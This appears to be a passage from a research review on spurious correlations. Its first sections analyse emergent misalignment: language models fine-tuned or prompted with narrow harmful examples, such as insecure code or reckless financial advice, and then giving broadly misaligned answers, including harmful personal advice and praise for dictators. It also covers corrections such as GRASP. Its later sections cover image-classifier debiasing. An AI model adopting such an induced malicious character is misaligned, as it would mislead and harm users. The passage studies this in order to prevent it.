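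| Topic of the eight examples | As earlier answers | As documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

For example, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support if the reckless advice appeared as earlier answers, but gave sensible advice if the same text appeared as documents. Under the Bayesian account of in-context learning, earlier answers are evidence about the character the model is playing, while a document is evidence only about whoever wrote it.

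In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues told the model to continue in the style of the documents. This raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 54% with harmful finance documents but had no effect with safe ones. They acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce the same result, since a model that imitates the documents as told would give misaligned answers only when the documents are harmful.

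The effect also depends on the model. It was weaker in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Several smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect of the finance examples was strongest with two to eight of them and weakened with more, because the model refused more often. A simple Bayesian learner would not show this decline, since more examples of the same kind should not make it less sure of the character.

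### The curator's intent as a common cause

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* gives emergent misalignment a causal graph. The intent of whoever created the data, C, affects both the task, T, and the character that the examples express, S:

T ← C → S.

According to the paper, the insecure-code examples came from a request for subtle, hidden flaws, as if a malicious programmer had written them. The paper argues that this request produced both the insecure code and a malicious character, and that fine-tuning cannot tell the two apart. It describes the fine-tuned model's answer y to a prompt x as an average over possible characters p:

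P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) P(p | x).

Fine-tuning raises P(p | x), the probability of the malicious character p given the prompt x, and the paper argues that it does so for every prompt, including those unrelated to code. As evidence, it cites the educational control, in which the curator's intent changed but the code stayed the same.

In this account, the spurious correlation is in the fine-tuning data, not in pretraining. The account even assumes that the task and the character are independent in the pretraining data, so that finding them together is a surprise. That assumption is doubtful, because the model needs associations from pretraining to recognise the character in the code. If hidden flaws were no more common in malicious programmers' code than in honest programmers' code, they would not be evidence of malice.

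C is also not a confounder within the insecure-code dataset, because it does not vary there. Every example has the same intent, task and character, just as every photograph in Yue and colleagues' account passes through the same pretrained network. Intent varies only between this dataset and the educational one. The graph shows how the data came to fit two rules, but the dataset contains no variation in C to adjust for.

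### Blocking the strongest direction of change

The proposed correction, GRASP, does not need the graph or any labels for the unwanted character. It assumes that the character pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. The character should then dominate the total change. The method has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, which trains a small correction ΔW to each weight matrix.
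2. For each matrix, find the single pattern uvᵀ that accounts for the largest part of ΔW, where u and v are vectors of length 1 (the top singular vectors). Then discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune again from the start, but remove this pattern from every gradient g:

g ← g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ.

The model keeps whatever it already represented along this direction, but fine-tuning can hardly add to it. The paper proves that the match between the pattern found and the character's true direction, where 1 is perfect, is at least

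1 − 2m/(a√r) − O(τ/(a√N)).

Here a is the average strength of the character's push, m is the strength of the task's average push, r is the number of directions over which the task is spread, τ is the variation between examples, and N is the number of examples. If the character's push is four times as strong as the task's and the task is spread over 25 directions, the second term is 2/(4 × 5) = 0.1, so the match is at least 0.9 when N is large. With 10 examples instead of 6,000, the last term would be about 24 times larger, so the guarantee is of little use for few-shot learning. If the core feature of a task causes the largest change, GRASP will block that instead.

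The paper tested GRASP on three datasets. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data and model size | Measure | Ordinary | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32 billion parameters | Misaligned answers, excluding incoherent ones | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | Insecure code on new programming tasks | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5 billion | Misaligned answers, excluding incoherent ones | 2.7% | 0.5% |
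| | Match to the style of the training advice (0–5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts, 1.5 billion | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |
| | Substance of financial advice (0–5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

In the first two cases, GRASP kept the narrow behaviour and removed most or all of the broad one. In the first case, an earlier method, which removes labelled directions from the model's internal activity during training, left 0.5% of answers misaligned and reduced insecure code to 84.8%. The third result is weaker than it looks because fine-tuning made the model's financial advice worse with or without GRASP. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 for substance.

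These scores come from general questions. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can do well on such questions and still be misaligned when a prompt resembles its training data, so GRASP also needs to be tested on prompts of that kind. The choice of direction also matters. When Nadaf blocked weight changes along the directions that distinguish reckless from cautious speakers, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. GRASP takes its directions from the weight changes themselves, which may be why it works better.

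### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that bad behaviour spreads from the training examples to similar prompts, as in any other generalisation, rather than because the model adopts a generally evil character. For 822 prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's representation of the prompt and the average representation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer with the best result.

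Two of their other findings are evidence against a single evil character causing the misalignment. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning advice into programming tasks, cut misalignment by about half on average. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code. When they removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, that model's misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

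Their direct comparison with an evil character is less convincing. They used either an instruction or eight demonstrations to make models act evil, and found that distance no longer predicted how evil the answers were. But they measured distance from the insecure-code data, which those prompts did not contain. The demonstrations were also evil answers to general questions, so the comparison does not show how narrow examples in a prompt generalise.

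Distance describes where misalignment appears, but not why insecure code leads to praise for dictators rather than just careless answers. A character that depends on the context could explain both the location and the form of the misalignment. In the formula above, P(p | x) can be higher for prompts that resemble the training data, which would also fit the results of Dubiński and colleagues. The evidence from Li and colleagues therefore rules out a character that appears equally in every context, but not the broader idea that models infer a character from examples.

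### Overtraining and measurement

Other explanations do not involve a harmful character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes some misalignment to training models against their own beliefs. It builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning on invalid solutions to maths problems makes models more inclined to evil. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. According to work cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured rates of misalignment also depend on the judge and the threshold, and can reflect a general loss of ability rather than misalignment.

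Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the effect to training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. In five of the seven runs with significant misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. These results show when misalignment appears, but not why further training on insecure code produces it. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, still had no significant misalignment in either run after eight steps of 128 examples each. Fine-tuning it on about 1,000 examples thus had less effect on its answers to unrelated questions than eight examples in a prompt had on Gemini's.

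## Which examples and training methods correct the bias with few labels?

Some corrections require the developer to know in advance that the background causes the bias, while others require extra labels or access to the model's weights. Many published tests use thousands of labels elsewhere in the procedure, even when the correction adds only twenty.

### Sixty-four de-biased pictures

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a small, carefully built training set for classifying people in CelebA as blond or non-blond. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier can do well by relying on gender. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

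They took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to turn blond hair brown or black and other hair blond. The set contained both versions of each photograph, 64 pictures in all. Because the editing model sometimes also changed eye colour or skin tone, they kept only its changes to the hair. Each age, hairstyle and background therefore appeared equally often in both classes. Changing only the hair breaks every other correlation, so this approach requires knowing the core feature but not the spurious one.

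Cohen-Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a CLIP model on such a set, and it had both high accuracy and high worst-group accuracy. The same model fine-tuned on CelebA, which has about 163,000 training images, was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. The researchers plotted average results over 64 random sets but did not give the numbers.

The small set worked only with pretraining. Networks trained from scratch were also fairly robust, but much less accurate, even with many more examples. They had to learn what hair looks like from a few women and then recognise it on men. CLIP was more accurate on men than would be expected of a network trained from scratch with the same accuracy on women. It also started as a classifier built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it probably needed the pictures only to refine a concept it already had.

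However, a set without men contains no evidence about gender. The experiment shows how to avoid learning a correlation from CelebA, not how to remove one that CLIP learned in pretraining. Removing one would probably require blond men as counterexamples. The method also needs more labels than it seems to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate by averaging accuracy over 32 random sets from a pool of 16,000 pictures, which a developer with 64 labels could not do. A simpler, unedited set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, though less well.

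### Keeping part of the original CLIP classifier

A developer can also combine the fine-tuned model with CLIP's original text-based classifier by averaging either their outputs or their weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that this can help even when the fine-tuning data are biased, because the original classifier was not trained on those data.

Suppose the original classifier gives a photo of a dog on the savannah a 0.8 probability of showing a dog, and the fine-tuned one, biased by its support set, gives 0.3. The average is 0.55, so the combined classifier is right. If the original classifier gives only 0.4 because CLIP associates savannah with lions, the average falls to 0.35 and the combined classifier is wrong. Averaging therefore protects against bias in the support set but preserves bias from pretraining. It needs extra labels only to choose how much weight each classifier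 gets.

Another common method is to train a new last layer first and then all the weights, so that early updates do not distort the pretrained features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this method was no more robust than ordinary full fine-tuning when the training data were biased.

### Choosing which photographs to label

In active learning, the developer trains a model on a few labelled examples and uses its predictions to choose which unlabelled examples to label next. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) chose the examples with the least certain predictions. They evaluated this method mainly on Waterbirds, in which 95% of landbirds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. The test photographs had no such correlation.

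The smallest Waterbirds experiment started with 32 labelled photographs and added 64, one at a time. Average accuracy over twelve starting sets was 69.9% when the added photographs were random and 85.6% when they were ones the model was uncertain about. A random set of 96 contains about five counterexamples (birds on the wrong background), and these were chosen far more often when selecting by uncertainty. In a larger experiment with 40 starting labels and 320 more, selecting uncertain photographs matched the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth as many labels. In *Plex* (2022), a study of the reliability of large pretrained models, a similar method saved only about 20–30% of the labels. The saving was probably larger in Waterbirds because random samples there contain so few counterexamples.

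Active selection either did not help networks without pretraining or made them worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes birds and backgrounds easier to separate, but the evidence is modest. A linear classifier identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time from pretrained features and 31% of the time from untrained ones, while guessing would be right 25% of the time.

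The method can fail when the bias is inherited. In the earlier example, training on a lion on the savannah and a dog on a lawn gives weights of (0.5, 0.5) if both weights start at zero. A dog on the savannah then scores 0, so the method selects it first. If pretraining has set the weights to (0, 2), the final weights are (−0.5, 1.5). The dog on the savannah now scores 2, and a lion on the savannah scores 1. Because the classifier is more confident about the counterexample than about the ordinary photograph, the method selects the ordinary one first. Adding some random photographs would give the developer a chance to find such confident mistakes.

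Active selection also needs accurate labels and a pool that contains counterexamples. It did no better than random selection on tissue and satellite images, which differ greatly from the pretraining images.

### Giving the selected examples more influence

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that well-chosen examples have too little effect once they join a large labelled set. A batch of 100 added to 4,500 makes up about 2% of the training loss. Their method keeps the batches separate and minimises

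L_n(θ) = ℓ₀(θ) + Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ − η∇L_{i−1}(θ)),

where θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ₀ is the average loss on the initial labels, ℓᵢ the average loss on batch i, and L_{i−1} the total from the previous round. The method thus measures the loss on each batch after a small training step of size η on the earlier data. For the first batch,

ℓ₁(θ − η∇ℓ₀) ≈ ℓ₁(θ) − η ∇ℓ₀·∇ℓ₁.

The last term lowers the total when a step that helps on the old examples also helps on the new ones. Relying more on the background helps on ordinary photographs but hurts on counterexamples, so the method discourages it.

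On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on birds with the wrong background from 39.1% to 69.0% with a selection method that favours varied and uncertain examples. On toxic comments, accuracy on counterexamples rose from 40.3% to 58.0% when Chew and Wang selected uncertain comments, and from 40.1% to 49.2% when they selected comments at random. Part of the gain therefore does not depend on selecting uncertain comments. The formula gives each batch of 100 as much weight as the first 4,500 examples together. Chew and Wang compare it only with ordinary training, so simply giving the new examples more weight might work as well.

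These experiments started with 4,500 labels and ended with 5,000. On Waterbirds, the method increased training time from 5 hours to 14. A developer who adds five labels to twenty needs the method much less, because the new examples already make up a fifth of the loss.

### Whitening the features

A linear probe may rely on the background more than the animal because the background produces a stronger signal. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) remove this advantage by rescaling the features before training the last layer.

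Their method first subtracts the average from the features and writes their covariance matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are directions in feature space, and the diagonal of Λ contains the variance λₖ along each direction. Whitening replaces a photograph's features x with

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀx,

which have a variance of 1 in every direction and are uncorrelated. A classifier with weights w gives the same scores as one with weights v = Λ^(1/2) Uᵀw on the whitened features, and

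‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ.

When several rules fit the training examples, logistic regression tends towards the one with the smallest weights. Without whitening, this favours directions with a large variance, because dividing by λₖ makes their penalty smaller. Whitening changes the penalty to Σₖ vₖ², which applies equally to all directions.

Suppose the features encode the background three times as strongly as the animal's shape, so that a photograph of a lion on the savannah has (shape, background) values of (1, 3) and one of a dog on a lawn has (−1, −3). The smallest weights that give these photographs scores of 1 and −1 are (0.1, 0.3). A dog on the savannah, (−1, 3), then scores 0.8 and is classified as a lion. Suppose the developer then whitens the features using many unlabelled photographs, 90% of which show the animal in its usual place. The weights become (0.5, 0.17), and the dog on the savannah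 scores 0. Whitening has removed the preference for the background, but the classifier still needs a counterexample to choose the right rule.

In this example, whitening based only on the two labelled photographs would change nothing. Holstege and colleagues show more generally that, when features outnumber examples and the two classes are the same size, the whitened classifier is

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)†y,

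where X contains the features of the labelled examples, y their labels, and † marks a generalised inverse. These are the smallest weights, on the original scale, that fit every label exactly, so a strong feature can keep its advantage. Whitening does not use labels, so a developer could estimate the covariance from unlabelled photographs instead.

With the full Waterbirds training set of 4,795 photographs, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are the spurious feature. The method assumes that strong features are more likely to be spurious. If the animal's shape gives the stronger signal, whitening removes a useful advantage. It can also amplify noise, especially when there are about as many examples as features, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the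 estimated variances.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

The best-known correction of this kind is from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained a network on the biased data, froze it, and trained a new last layer on separate data with the same number of examples of each combination of class and spurious feature. This can work if the network has learned the core feature but its old last layer gives the spurious one too much weight.

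LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried to reduce the labelling this requires. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. "Class-balanced" means the same number of examples from each class but not from each background, and "disagreements" are examples that the finished network and an earlier version of it answer differently.

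| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Toxic comments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, class-balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| New last layer, class-balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer adjusted on disagreements | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| New last layer, all combinations balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Selecting examples by disagreement requires as few as 20 additional labels. But the network has already learned from thousands of labelled examples, and LaBonte and colleagues tuned the method on a small set of examples labelled for the spurious feature.

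*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) finds that retraining the last layer on separate data helps mainly because that data is better balanced than the training data. Retraining sometimes helped even when the two sets seemed equally unbalanced, which surprised the researchers, but it did not beat ordinary training when their balance was really the same. The experiments did not support the researchers' first explanation, that the old last layer was biased because training had pulled each class's features towards an average dominated by ordinary examples. Some methods improve the balance indirectly, by giving more weight to examples the network gets wrong.

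In the Waterbirds tests of Holstege and colleagues, the rarest combination had 13 photographs, so each balanced set contained 13 from each of the four combinations, or 52 in total. Whitening improved worst-group accuracy here too, even though it estimated the covariance from only these 52. Again, the experiment used more than a few labels, because the final classifier averaged ten such sets, which could include up to 320 different photographs, and the network had first trained on the full training set.

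For a linear probe in few-shot learning, the equivalent correction is to balance the support set. The frozen features still limit this correction. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retrained classifiers were still susceptible to spurious correlations on data that included medical images. But the method may complement pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that, on satellite images from later years, pretraining and a balanced last layer mostly corrected different mistakes, and combining them kept most of the benefit of each.

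### Removing the background

A developer can remove the background from the photographs instead of changing the classifier. The cropping experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that this can raise accuracy even with only 25 labeled photographs per task.

Removing backgrounds only from the support set may not be enough because the resulting images, like photographs taken in front of blank walls, don't change the weight the model inherited for background features. That weight no longer matters if the developer also removes backgrounds from the queries, as Luo and colleagues did.

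Cropping by hand is impractical for a system that must classify thousands of photographs. Automatic cropping would make mistakes, and no crop can remove a spurious feature that is on the animal, such as a collar.

### A decision with twenty labels

The table compares what the corrections need. The label counts refer to the smallest tests described above.

| Correction | Must the developer know the spurious feature? | Labels in the test | What the developer must be able to change |
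|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | No, but must know the core feature | 64 pictures, plus more for tuning | All weights |
| Active selection | No | 96 | All weights |
| Meta-learning from selected examples | No | 5,000 | All weights |
| Whitening | No | 52 per balanced set, after 4,795 | Last layer |
| Balanced last layer | Yes | 52 per balanced set, after 4,795 | Last layer |
| Last layer adjusted on disagreements | Only for tuning | 20, after thousands | Last layer |
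| Background removal | Yes | 25 | Photographs |

Suppose a developer wants to use CLIP to tell lions from dogs. She has 1,000 unlabelled photographs, can label only 20 of them, and suspects that the classifier will rely on the background. Half of the photographs show lions and half show dogs, and 10% of each class have the background typical of the other class.

First she can check whether CLIP already has the bias. She cuts the animals out of 100 unlabelled photographs, pastes each one onto both a savannah and a lawn, and counts how often the background changes the prediction of CLIP's text-based classifier. If it rarely does, the main danger is a misleading support set.

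She should choose five photographs of each combination of animal and background, rather than 20 at random. A random set would contain two counterexamples on average, but it would have a 12% chance of containing none and only a 40% chance of including both a lion on a lawn and a dog on the savannah. She can use CLIP to find candidates by searching for phrases such as "a dog on the savannah", then label them herself. If she cannot find enough, she can paste labelled animals onto the missing backgrounds. She should then do the same for the ordinary combinations, so that traces of editing do not become a new spurious feature.

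With so few labels, training a new last layer on CLIP's frozen features is a sensible start. She can whiten the features using all 1,000 photographs, although the published experiments do not cover this combination with 20 labels. She has no labels to spare for tuning, so she should keep the standard settings.

She can repeat the background test with the new classifier. A classifier that always answers "dog" would pass this test, so she also needs to measure accuracy. She can train on 19 photographs, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for all 20, keeping edited copies of the same animal on the same side of the split. If the true accuracy is 90%, the estimate will have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious failure but too large to compare two good methods. Real counterexamples are worth including in this check because Qu and Xie's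 model learned to handle pasted objects without improving much on other unusual combinations.

If changing the background still changes many answers, the frozen features probably do not separate the animal from its surroundings well enough. She can then try full fine-tuning on the same balanced photographs, or remove the background from every photograph, including the queries. If she can only prompt the model, she can use the 20 photographs as demonstrations, with five of each combination.
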